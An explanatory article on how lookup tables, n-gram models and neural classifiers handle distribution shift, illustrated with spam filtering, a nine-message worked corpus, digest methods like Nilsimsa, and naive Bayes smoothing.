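# How lookup tables, n-gram models and neural networks classify inputs unlike their training data

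## What is distribution shift, and why does training data not settle what happens on new inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "legitimate". Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, called training data. To train a spam filter, someone collects emails, labels each one, and runs a learning procedure on them. The procedure returns a rule that labels any email, including those written after training ended. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs and labels in training and the distribution in use. It is constant in spam filtering because the products on offer change, the recipients change, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

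Developers usually check a classifier on test data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. If they set aside a random fifth of one collection of emails, the test emails are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training emails. Emails from a different source, such as another company's inboxes or the following year, are out-of-distribution. In-distribution scores can be very high. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) surveys detectors for phishing (email that tricks people into giving away sensitive information) and lists several studies with detection rates of 97% or 98%. Fernando and Komninos add that this work does not account for how phishing changes, and that a fixed detector slowly goes out of date.

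### A corpus of nine messages

Nine short messages are enough to work through most of the mechanisms by hand. Four are training data and five are test messages.

| Name | Text | Correct label | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | claim your free prize now | spam | training |
| S2 | free pills order now | spam | training |
| L1 | your meeting is now at noon | legitimate | training |
| L2 | order the lunch for noon | legitimate | training |
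| T1 | claim your free prize now | spam | test: a copy of S1 |
| T2 | claim your free pills now | spam | test: known words in a new combination |
| T3 | cla1m your fr3e pr1ze now | spam | test: S1 with altered spelling |
| T4 | you have been selected for a complimentary gift | spam | test: a similar offer in other words |
| T5 | is the meeting room free | legitimate | test: an innocent use of "free" |

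T4 shares only the word "for" with the training messages, and that word comes from a legitimate one. T5 tests for the opposite error, in which a filter discards a harmless message. Four training messages are too few for a practical filter, but they let a reader check every count.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the text of a message and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that the next email to arrive has text x and label y. There are two equivalent ways to split it, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets side by side:

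P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the probability that a message has text x and label y, differs between training and use. This probability equals P(x)P(y | x) and also P(y)P(x | y). P(x) is how often a text occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that a message with that text has label y. P(y) is the share of each class in all the mail, and P(x | y) is how often a text occurs within one class. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call distribution shift "dataset shift" and define its main types by which factor changes and which stays the same.

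Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a firm opens an office in Lisbon and its staff start receiving mail in Portuguese. What counts as spam has not changed, but the firm's spam filter now handles texts that were rare or absent in its training data.

Label shift, also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift" (*Factorizable joint shift revisited*, 2026), is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, spammers might send the same messages as before, but more of them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is spam equal the odds before anyone reads it, P(spam) / P(legitimate), multiplied by how many times more common its wording is in spam than in legitimate mail. If the wording is three times as common in spam and 32% of all mail is spam, the odds are 0.47 × 3, which is a 59% chance of spam. If 90% of all mail is spam, the odds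 are 9 × 3, which is a 96% chance. The 32% and 90% figures are the lowest and highest daily shares of spam in one person's mail over one month, as reported in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004).

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the correct label for the same text changes. For example, a shop's newsletter is legitimate while the recipient wants it, but becomes spam if the shop keeps sending it after she cancels her subscription. A classifier cannot distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

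The term "concept shift" has slightly different definitions in the literature. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in P(y | x) with P(x) fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use that definition only for problems where the input causes the label. Where the label causes the input, they use the term for a change in P(x | y) with P(y) fixed. Spam detection is arguably a problem of this second kind, since a sender decides to advertise pills and then writes the words. On that reading, a new style of spam is concept shift even though the criteria for what counts as spam have not changed.

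Real mail can also show more than one type of shift at once. Fernando and Komninos call it dual change when P(x) and P(y | x) both change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for common tasks. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors change because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve, though it seems doubtful that such cases are rare in spam.

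### How real spam streams change

Fawcett, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, objected that his colleagues treated spam filtering as a static problem, and he collected data to show that it changes. A public archive had received 146 ± 55 spam messages a week during 2002, and Fawcett himself had saved 12.3 ± 6.4 legitimate messages a week. Combining the two gives a weekly spam share between 67% and 99%, but this mailbox is artificial because the spam and the legitimate mail went to different people. Better evidence that the share changes comes from a month of one user's mail, where it ranged more widely, from 32% to 90%. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, puts spam at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, but a worldwide average is weak evidence about any one inbox.

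The content of spam changed as well. For each week of 2002, Fawcett compared how often a term appeared in the archive with its average weekly frequency. He marked a burst when the term appeared more than four times in the week and a chi-squared test (which checks whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance) gave p < 0.01. Some terms, such as "free" and "click", came and went all year. "Nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" burst together in week 18, with a wave of messages asking for help in moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. "Christmas" burst late in the year and presumably does so every year. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards of "Iraq's Most Wanted", then quickly subsided, and few of the terms peculiar to it kept much predictive power. Fawcett concluded that constant, seasonal and one-off patterns overlap in spam, rather than one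 concept giving way to the next in an orderly sequence.

Distribution shift can happen without anyone intending it, and it isn't limited to spam. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier for questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users have no evident reason to fool the classifier. It was a version of BERT, a neural network that Google had trained on a large body of general text. One copy, which the researchers trained once and then left unchanged, got gradually worse over 52 weeks. A second copy, which they retrained every quarter on all the data so far, held up much better.

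Adversarial shift is distribution shift caused by someone who changes inputs so that the classifier will mislabel them, as when a spammer writes "v.ia.g.ra" to get past a word filter. Fawcett treats it separately from the coming and going of topics, because spammers have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail to the filter. Ordinary drift may leave unchanged the features (the properties of the input that a classifier uses as evidence) on which a filter depends, but an adversary tries to find and exploit them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift, so the change need not be confined to one factor of P(x, y). This is in tension with their decision to set aside the mixed cases.

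### Why the training data leave the answer open

Even a perfectly labelled training set is compatible with many rules. Here are four that fit the small corpus:

- a message is spam if it contains "free";
- a message is spam if its last word is "now";
- a message is spam unless it contains "noon";
- a message is spam only if it repeats S1 or S2 word for word.

Each rule labels all four training messages correctly, but the rules disagree about a new message, "call me now". The rules about "now" and "noon" label it spam, while the rule about "free" and the word-for-word rule label it legitimate. S1, S2, L1 and L2 don't determine which label is correct.

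T1 repeats a training message, so we assume its label carries over. The other four test texts are new, and all 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them are compatible with the training data. Each text is spam in eight of these labellings and legitimate in the other eight, so any classifier's accuracy on the four texts averages exactly 50% over the 16 labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that Wolpert and Schaffer proved the general result in the 1990s. Averaged over all two-class problems, every learner classifies half of the unseen examples correctly. The theorem applies to any new inputs, even without distribution shift.

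The choice among the rules must therefore depend on something other than the data, called the learner's inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins (1995) cite a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who counted as bias anything that leads a learner to prefer one rule to another, apart from how well the rules fit the examples. Bias in this sense does not imply unfairness. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that every mechanical procedure for drawing conclusions from data must have such a bias. It adds that many standard algorithms take their bias as a second input, in the form of a model that a person chooses for the problem.

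Learning nonetheless works, which Goldblum and colleagues explain by noting that the theorem's average gives every possible labelling equal weight, and nearly all of those labellings have no pattern. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Yet the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below their raw size. They also found that the language model GPT-3 favours simple number sequences, and that even untrained networks with random weights share this tendency. A bias towards simple rules therefore suits real-world data. But it doesn't help choose between the rules about "free", "now" and "noon" in the small corpus, which are about equally simple. Goldblum and colleagues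 also distinguish the theorem's hard problems from failures on out-of-distribution inputs.

Lookup tables, n-gram models and neural networks have different biases, largely because they keep different information from their training examples. A lookup table stores whole messages and labels a new one by matching it to them, exactly or by similarity. Its bias is that matching messages have the same label. An n-gram model keeps only counts, for each class, of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters (a single word is a 1-gram). Its bias is that short fragments indicate the label, largely regardless of the text around them. A neural network keeps only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the labels. Its bias is much harder to write down because it depends on the network's design, any earlier training and how the weights are adjusted.

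How a model classifies new inputs also depends partly on luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On in-distribution test data, the copies' accuracies ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the copies on sentence pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

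In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data but differ on other inputs. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, often by changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They distinguish it from cases where the training data favor the wrong feature. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Identically trained copies should all share that kind of fault, whereas underspecification makes the copies differ from one another, so testing one is weaker evidence about the others.

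It is less clear how far this applies to larger models. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights) and reported highly consistent training across random seeds, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much separately trained models differ in the probabilities they give to each next word or piece of a word. Larger models became more similar again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was weakest on infrequent words and on content words. These results are compatible because models can perform similarly overall and still differ on rare words, which new waves of spam tend to contain.

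### Measuring a filter

Most filters give each message a score and label it spam if the score is above a threshold. Suppose four spam messages score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five legitimate ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches three of the four spam messages, so its recall, the share of spam it catches, is 75%. It also flags one of the five legitimate messages, so its false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages it labels spam, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would reduce the false positive rate to zero and recall to 50%.

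The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Losing a real message is usually far worse than seeing an unwanted one. If it is ten times worse, and the scores are accurate probabilities, the filter should flag a message only if its score is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Fawcett found little agreement on the figure. One early filter used a threshold of 0.999, and a data-mining contest in 2003 capped the false positive rate at 1% without a stated reason. He thought only the user could know how harmful each error would be.

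Label shift alone does not change recall or the false positive rate, because each is measured within one class, but it does change how much of the spam folder is legitimate mail. The filter above has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. If it receives 1,000 messages and 90% are spam, it puts 675 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones in the folder, so about 3% of the folder is legitimate mail. If only 32% are spam, it puts 240 spam messages and 136 legitimate ones there, and the legitimate share rises to 36%. Accuracy, the share of all messages labelled correctly, is a worse guide. In a week when 99% of the mail is spam, a filter that flags everything is 99% accurate even though it sends every legitimate message to the spam folder.

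AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random spam message scores above a random legitimate one. The four spam and five legitimate scores make 20 pairs, and the spam message has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can stay high when a classifier fails seriously under distribution shift. Suppose that new wording halves all nine scores. Their order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.85, but the highest spam score is now 0.475. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so recall falls from 75% to zero.

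## What does a lookup table do with a message it has not stored?

The simplest lookup table for spam filtering stores known spam messages and flags a new message only if it is identical to one of them. It delivers everything else. In the small corpus, such a filter flags T1, which is a copy of S1, but delivers the other three spam messages, T2, T3 and T4, along with the legitimate message, T5. Catching any of those three requires a looser match, which is more likely to flag legitimate mail.

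### Exact matching

Filters that look for exact copies usually compare hashes instead of full texts. A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-1, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Identical texts always have the same hash, but changing a single character produces an unrelated one. Mail servers can share hashes of the spam their users report without disclosing the messages.

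Exact matching rarely flags legitimate mail, because it does so only when a stored label is wrong or out of date, as with the newsletter whose reader has cancelled her subscription. But spammers can evade it very easily. *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (Damiani et al., 2004) points out that a spammer can insert a few random characters, known as hash busters, anywhere in each copy of a message. Each copy then has a different hash, and the recipient hardly notices the added characters.

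### How often is the next message new?

The usefulness of an exact-match table depends on how often the next message is one it has never seen. The Good-Turing estimate gives this chance from the table's own records:

chance that the next message is new ≈ messages seen exactly once / all messages seen

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next message will be one the table has not stored. The estimate is the number of messages seen exactly once divided by the total number logged, counting every copy. If a server has logged 100,000 messages and 20,000 of them appeared only once, the estimate is 20%. According to McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. They show that for a sample of m items the estimate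 is wrong by at most 1/m on average, which is negligible here. They also prove a bound for any single sample, which for this log puts the true chance below about 23% with 95% confidence.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives an intuitive reason why the formula works. Removing one message from the log leaves no copy behind only if that message appeared exactly once. If we test each message separately this way, the fraction that leave no copy is the Good-Turing estimate. Each removed message stands in for the next one to arrive, so the method assumes no distribution shift. If a spammer starts adding hash busters tomorrow, all of his messages will be new, even if the estimate from today's log is low.

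The estimate also assumes that messages arrive independently, which is doubtful for spam because bulk mailings arrive in runs. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) consider a simple case where each item repeats the previous one with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn at random from a very long list. If p is 0.1, the Good-Turing estimate is at most 10% on average, because an item that appears only once must differ from the one before it, and this happens at most 10% of the time. But if the list is much longer than the log, a fresh draw from it is almost certain to be new. They correct the estimate by leaving out a window of neighbouring items along with the item they are checking.

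### Nilsimsa, a digest for similar messages

A similarity digest is a short code designed so that similar texts get similar codes. Damiani and colleagues studied one called Nilsimsa, an open-source method for recognising altered copies of the same spam. It works as follows:

1. A window of five characters slides along the text, one character at a time.
2. At each position, the program takes trigrams, or groups of three characters, from the window. They need not be adjacent, so the window "claim" yields "cla" and "aim" but also "cam".
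3. A hash function assigns each trigram to one of 256 buckets, and the program adds one to that bucket's count.
4. At the end of the text, each bucket becomes one bit. In the original version the bit is 1 if the bucket's count is above the average for all buckets, and 0 otherwise. The result is a code of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
5. To compare two messages, the program counts the positions at which their codes have the same bit and subtracts 128.

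Identical codes score 128. Two random codes agree at 128 positions on average, so they score about 0. Damiani and colleagues changed step 4 to make the code harder to manipulate. They divided each bucket's count by its usual level in a large collection of mail, then set the bit to 1 if the result was above the median.

The designer of Nilsimsa proposed treating two messages as the same if they score above 24. Damiani and colleagues considered this too risky and raised the threshold to 54. They put the chance that two random codes score above 24 at 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, and above 54 at 7.39 × 10⁻¹². The normal approximation reproduces the second figure but gives ten times the first. With either estimate for 24, a legitimate message compared with a million stored spam digests would match more than a hundred by accident. At 54, the chance of any accidental match among a million is below 1 in 100,000.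 In a test on 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam messages, they saw no false positives.

That calculation assumes that the codes of unrelated messages are random, like coin flips, but some trigrams are common throughout a language, so unrelated messages in English tend to have the same bits set. Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec (2008), in *Improving Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection*, compared 50 legitimate emails with a database of 100 others at the same threshold of 54. About 2% of the pairs matched without email headers, which is billions of times the calculated rate, and about 7.5% matched with them. Half of the database was legitimate mail, and some of the matches may come from replies that quote the same text, so a table containing only spam might do better.

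### Attacks on the digest

Damiani and colleagues tested four ways of altering a spam message so that its digest no longer matches the original.

The first experiment added random characters to the end of the text, up to 250% of its original length. The score fell slowly and stayed above 54, because random text raises all the buckets by about the same amount. Sarafijanovic and colleagues repeated this experiment with 20 spam messages and obtained almost the same curve, but they continued to 800%, and the average score fell below 54 soon after 250%. Since spammers can easily add more padding, they called the original conclusion misleading.

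The second attack replaced words with synonyms from a thesaurus. It lowered the score faster than random padding did, but the digest still matched when 20% of the text had changed. Damiani and colleagues stopped at 20% because they thought further replacements would change the meaning. That limit seems to make the test too easy. T4 makes much the same kind of offer as S1 but shares no words with it, and a spammer who rewrites a message from scratch does not need a synonym for each word.

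The third attack replaced characters with lookalikes, as in "s3cur1ty". Scattered changes like these affect the digest more than changing whole words does. One altered character changes 24 trigrams, so five scattered ones change 120, while replacing a five-letter word changes only 66. The digest kept working until about 20% of the characters had changed, by which point the text is hard to read. T3 alters 3 of the 25 characters in S1, or 12%.

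The fourth attack, aimed addition, exploits the published algorithm. The spammer computes the message's digest and finds the buckets with low counts. He then adds text one character at a time, choosing the character that sends the most trigrams to those buckets. As their counts rise, their bits change from 0 to 1. Adding about 10% to the message's length was enough to defeat the digest.

In response, Damiani and colleagues proposed storing several digests of each spam message, each made with a different hash function in step 3. The server picks two of the functions at random whenever it checks a message. They found that text aimed at one function had little effect on a digest made with another, even when the added text was more than twice as long as the attack needed. A spammer would have to defeat all the functions at once, which Damiani and colleagues expected to require much longer additions.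 The defence needs more storage and network traffic, and it does little against plain padding, which dilutes every digest in the same way.

To deal with padding, Sarafijanovic and colleagues took 60-character samples from random positions in each email, made a Nilsimsa digest of each sample, and scored two emails by their best-matching pair of samples. Padding cannot dilute a sample of fixed length, and copies of the same spam still matched with high probability after 800% padding. The rate of false matches stayed about the same, which the researchers considered too high for practical use. They suggested first discarding any sample that matches known innocent text, but did not test this.

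Nilsimsa is still in use. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) applies it to the internet addresses that malicious software looks up. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) lists three newer digests, TLSH, ssdeep and sdhash, as the most common for comparing files. According to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025), ssdeep was adapted from spamsum, a spam-filtering tool for email signatures.

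The newer digests vary widely in how well they withstand deliberate changes. In *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests*, Oliver, Forman and Cheng ran a program on 500 text and web files that tried random edits and kept whichever lowered the similarity most, for up to 500 rounds. On files under 10,000 bytes, it always defeated ssdeep (after 6.9 rounds on average) and sdhash (after 14.5), but it defeated TLSH on only 20.6% of the files. They work for Trend Micro, which developed TLSH, so an independent test would be more convincing. They left out Nilsimsa because of its high false positive rate.

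### Nearest-neighbour classification

A digest filter stores only spam and checks whether a new message is close enough to any of it. Nearest-neighbour classification stores legitimate messages too, and gives a new message the label of the stored message most similar to it. A common variant, k-nearest neighbours, takes a majority vote among the k most similar messages. Training consists of storing the examples, so the filter can use a newly reported message at once.

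One simple measure of similarity is word overlap, the number of distinct words that two messages share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. T2 and S1 share "claim", "your", "free" and "now". Together they contain six distinct words, so their overlap is 4/6. These are the overlaps for the whole corpus:

| | S1 (spam) | S2 (spam) | L1 (legitimate) | L2 (legitimate) | Label from nearest neighbour |
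|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5/5 | 2/7 | 2/9 | 0 | spam (correct) |
| T2 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/9 | 0 | spam (correct) |
| T3 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 2/9 | 0 | spam (correct) |
| T4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | legitimate (wrong) |
| T5 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 2/9 | 1/9 | legitimate (correct) |

Four of the five labels are correct, compared with two for exact matching, but T3's label is less secure than T2's. T2 is much closer to S1 than to any legitimate message. T3's overlap is 0.25 with S1 and 0.22 with L1, and both overlaps come from the same two words, "your" and "now". S1 scores higher only because it is shorter than L1. If the spammer added the word "noon" to T3, its overlap with L1 would rise to 3/9, its overlap with S1 would fall to 2/9, and the filter would deliver it.

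T4 gets L2's label because both contain the word "for". A nearest-neighbour classifier always finds a match, even when no stored message is relevant. A developer can require a minimum similarity, but then has to choose a default label for messages below it. If the default is to deliver them, T4 still reaches the inbox.

The minimum overlap is also hard to set. Suppose a table stores only spam and flags any message whose overlap with a stored message reaches the minimum. The minimum must be no higher than 0.25 to catch T3, the disguised spam. But L1, a real message about a meeting, has an overlap of 2/9, or about 0.22, with S1, so a minimum of 0.2 would flag L1 as well as T3.

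### A test on real mail

Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) compared a nearest-neighbour filter with naive Bayes in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*. Naive Bayes is a classifier that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a message is spam from which words it contains, treating the words as independent of one another within each class. The researchers thought storing examples might suit spam because its topics are so varied that spam messages may have few features in common. Their collection, Ling-Spam, has 2,893 messages, of which 2,412 came from a moderated linguistics mailing list and 481 were spam that one of the researchers had received.

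The filters represented each message by which words it contained from a list of between 50 and 700, selected for how much their presence or absence reveals about the label. For ten-fold cross-validation, the collection was split at random into ten parts, and each part served once as the test set for filters trained on the other nine.

The researchers considered three uses of a filter and rated how bad it would be to block a legitimate message in each. If the filter only marks suspected spam, they treated this error as equal to missing one spam message. If it returns the message and asks the sender to try again, they treated the error as 9 times as bad, and if it deletes the message, 999 times as bad. The nearest-neighbour filter applies these ratings by counting each legitimate neighbour as 1, 9 or 999 votes. For example, with two neighbours and 9 votes for each legitimate one, it would still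 flag T2, whose nearest neighbours are both spam. It would deliver T3, because L1's nine votes outweigh S1's single vote.

The table gives results for each filter with its best-performing word list. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam. The summary measure is the total cost ratio, which is the cost of having no filter divided by the cost of the filter's errors. A ratio below 1 means the user would be better off without the filter.

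| Cost of blocking a legitimate message | Filter | Recall | Precision | Total cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | naive Bayes | 82.4% | 99.0% | 5.41 |
| 1 | nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 85.3% | 95.9% | 5.35 |
| 9 | naive Bayes | 77.6% | 99.5% | 3.82 |
| 9 | nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 74.1% | 99.0% | 2.99 |
| 999 | naive Bayes | 63.7% | 100% | 2.86 |
| 999 | nearest neighbour, k = 2 | 54.3% | 100% | 2.22 |
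| 999 | nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 74.1% | 99.0% | 0.12 |

At costs of 1 and 9, naive Bayes and the nearest-neighbour filter with k = 1 did not differ statistically significantly. Both did far better than the hand-written keyword rules in Microsoft's Outlook 2000, whose ratio was 1.84 at a cost of 1 and below 1 at the higher costs.

The ratio for the filter with k = 1 depends heavily on how many errors a blocked legitimate message counts as. The filter's ratios imply that it missed about 125 spam messages and blocked about four legitimate ones. If each blocked legitimate message counts as 9 errors, the total is 4 × 9 + 125 = 161, compared with 481 with no filter, so the ratio is 481 / 161 = 2.99. If each counts as 999 errors, those four messages add almost 4,000 to the total, and the ratio falls to 0.12.

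Naive Bayes has the best ratio at a cost of 999, but it beat having no filter only when its word list had 300 words. The nearest-neighbour filter with k = 2 beat having no filter at several consecutive list sizes. Androutsopoulos and colleagues preferred it because a user could not expect to find the one size at which Naive Bayes works. Using more neighbours did not help. Their software counted every message tied at each of the k smallest distances, so k = 10 could bring in over 500 neighbours, most of them legitimate, and recall at a cost of 1 fell to 34.5%.

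These are in-distribution results, and the collection probably makes the task easier than in a real inbox. The legitimate mail all comes from a linguistics list, so words about linguistics are good evidence that a message is legitimate. The researchers removed duplicate spam only if the copies arrived on the same day, so a random split could put copies from different days in both the training and test sets. That would favour a filter that works by finding similar stored messages.

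### Generalisation depends on the similarity measure

A lookup table generalises only to new messages that its similarity measure counts as close to a stored one. Storing more messages adds possible matches without changing what counts as close. Different measures can rank the same messages in opposite orders. By word overlap, T2 is closer to S1 than T3 is, at 0.67 against 0.25. By edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, T3 is closer. It is three edits from S1, while T2 is four edits away because "pills" replaces "prize".

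The choice of units matters for the same reason. *Automatically detecting spam at the cloud level using text fingerprints* (Tibeica and Toma, 2012) describes a method developed at the security company Bitdefender that turns each word into one or more characters of a code and compares codes by edit distance. After training it on 865,000 spam messages and requiring a similarity of at least 0.75 for a match, Tibeica and Toma found no false positives among 500,000 legitimate emails and newsletters. T2 has four of S1's five words in the same positions, so it would score roughly 0.8 and match. T3 keeps only two, so it would score roughly 0.4 and not match, even though a person would recognise it at once as a copy of S1.

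None of these measures helps with T4, because "complimentary gift" and "free prize" are similar only in meaning. A table could instead compare embeddings from a neural network, and the matches it found would then depend on what the network had learned.

A similarity measure can also rate two messages as alike when they differ in a way that matters. *DarkDiff* (Hartel, Haspels and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two nearly identical phishing emails. The bank named in the email matters, but whether the greeting is "Mr" or "Ms" does not. Word overlap counts either change as one replaced word, so no cutoff can separate the two changes.

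## How does an n-gram model score words and phrases it has never seen?

An n-gram model scores a message by adding up the evidence from its fragments. The message as a whole does not have to resemble any training example, so T2, which puts known words in a new combination, is no harder to score than an exact copy. Fragments that have no counts are harder to score. A model can skip them, give them a default value, or use the counts of shorter fragments instead.

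### Naive Bayes

The simplest n-gram model for spam is naive Bayes with single words. It is decades old but still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026). It starts from Bayes' rule. For a message m:

P(spam | m) / P(legitimate | m) = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(m | spam) / P(m | legitimate)]

A developer can estimate the class priors, P(spam) and P(legitimate), from the share of each class in the training data. But they can't estimate P(m | spam) or P(m | legitimate) by counting how often the message m occurs in each class, because most new messages don't appear in the training data.

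Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe the two assumptions that make the problem manageable. One is that word order does not matter. The other is the independence assumption, under which finding "free" in a spam message does not change the chance of finding "prize" there too. P(m | spam) is then the product of the probabilities of the separate words, and P(w | spam) is the number of times the word w occurs in spam divided by the number of words in all the spam. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

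log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)]

Each occurrence of a word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the words around it.

The independence assumption is false, since "free" and "prize" often appear together. Naive Bayes is usually overconfident as a result, because it counts two words from one stock phrase as separate pieces of evidence. It can still rank messages well. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, cite several studies that found the method surprisingly effective despite this assumption.

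### Add-one smoothing

Raw counts cause a worse problem because they give unseen words a probability of zero. "Claim" never occurs in the legitimate training messages, so any message containing it gets a probability of zero for the legitimate class, whatever other words it contains. T5, the question about a meeting room, gets zero for both classes, because "free" is missing from the legitimate mail and "meeting" from the spam. Its odds are therefore 0/0, which is undefined.

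Add-one smoothing, or Laplace smoothing, adds 1 to every count:

P(w | class) = (count of w in the class + 1) / (words in the class + V)

V is the number of different words in all the training data. Adding it to the denominator keeps the probabilities in each class summing to 1. The small corpus has 9 words of spam, 11 words of legitimate mail and 14 different words, so the denominators are 9 + 14 = 23 and 11 + 14 = 25. "Free" occurs twice in spam and never in legitimate mail, so it multiplies the odds of spam by (3/23) / (1/25) = 3.26. "Meeting" multiplies them by (1/23) / (2/25) = 0.54.

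Jurafsky and Martin advise skipping words that occur in neither class. Smoothing them would favour whichever class has less training text. In this example, each such word would multiply the odds of spam by 25/23, or about 1.09, without any evidence that the word indicates spam.

The table gives the results with equal priors. Odds above 1 mean spam.

| | Known words and their factors | Words skipped | Odds of spam | Label |
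|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | claim 2.17 × your 1.09 × free 3.26 × prize 2.17 × now 1.63 | 0 | 27 | spam (correct) |
| T2 | claim 2.17 × your 1.09 × free 3.26 × pills 2.17 × now 1.63 | 0 | 27 | spam (correct) |
| T3 | your 1.09 × now 1.63 | 3 | 1.8 | spam (correct) |
| T4 | for 0.54 | 7 | 0.54 | legitimate (wrong) |
| T5 | is 0.54 × the 0.54 × meeting 0.54 × free 3.26 | 1 | 0.52 | legitimate (correct) |

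T1 and T2 have the same odds because "prize" and "pills" have the same counts.

Respelling hides T3's three most suspicious words from the filter, which still catches it only because "your" and "now" are more common in spam. The odds of 1.8 mean a 64% chance of spam, well below the threshold of 10/11 for a user who considers losing a real message ten times as bad as receiving a spam one. If only 32% of mail is spam, the odds fall to 0.83 and the filter passes T3 as legitimate.

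T4's label depends entirely on "for", which occurs once, in the message about lunch.

The filter classifies T5 correctly because three ordinary words narrowly outweigh "free". If the sender had written "is the room free now", the odds would be 1.6 and the filter would flag the message.

### Graham's filter

A variant by the programmer Paul Graham handles rare and unseen words differently. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, trained it on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages of his own, including their headers. It works as follows:

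1. For each word, divide its count in spam by the number of spam messages to get b. Double its count in legitimate mail and divide by the number of legitimate messages to get g. Neither b nor g may exceed 1.
2. The word's spam probability is p = b / (b + g). Because of the doubling, a word that is equally common in both classes gets 1/3 instead of 1/2, which protects legitimate mail.
3. Raise any p below 0.01 to 0.01, and lower any p above 0.99 to 0.99.
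4. Give a word p = 0.4 if it is new, or if its counts add up to less than five after the doubling.
5. Take the fifteen words whose p is farthest from 0.5 and combine them as Πp / (Πp + Π(1 − p)), where Π means the product over the fifteen words. Flag the message if the result is above 0.9.

The formula in step 5 is naive Bayes with equal priors. Graham left the priors out because the share of spam in his mail varied so much, even from hour to hour, that an overall figure seemed worthless. The limits in step 3 act as smoothing. Without them, a word found only in spam would have p = 1, and no amount of innocent text could outweigh it.

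Graham chose 0.4 by trial and error, and reasoned that a new word is probably innocent because "spam words tend to be all too familiar". The choice hardly matters in a long message, since 0.4 is too close to 0.5 for new words to be among the fifteen words the filter uses, but it can decide the result in a short one. Each new word multiplies the odds of spam by 0.4/0.6, so a message of eight new words gets a 4% chance of being spam, and spam made up entirely of new words reaches the inbox. In the small corpus, no word reaches the minimum of five occurrences, so every word would get 0.4 and the filter would deliver even T1.

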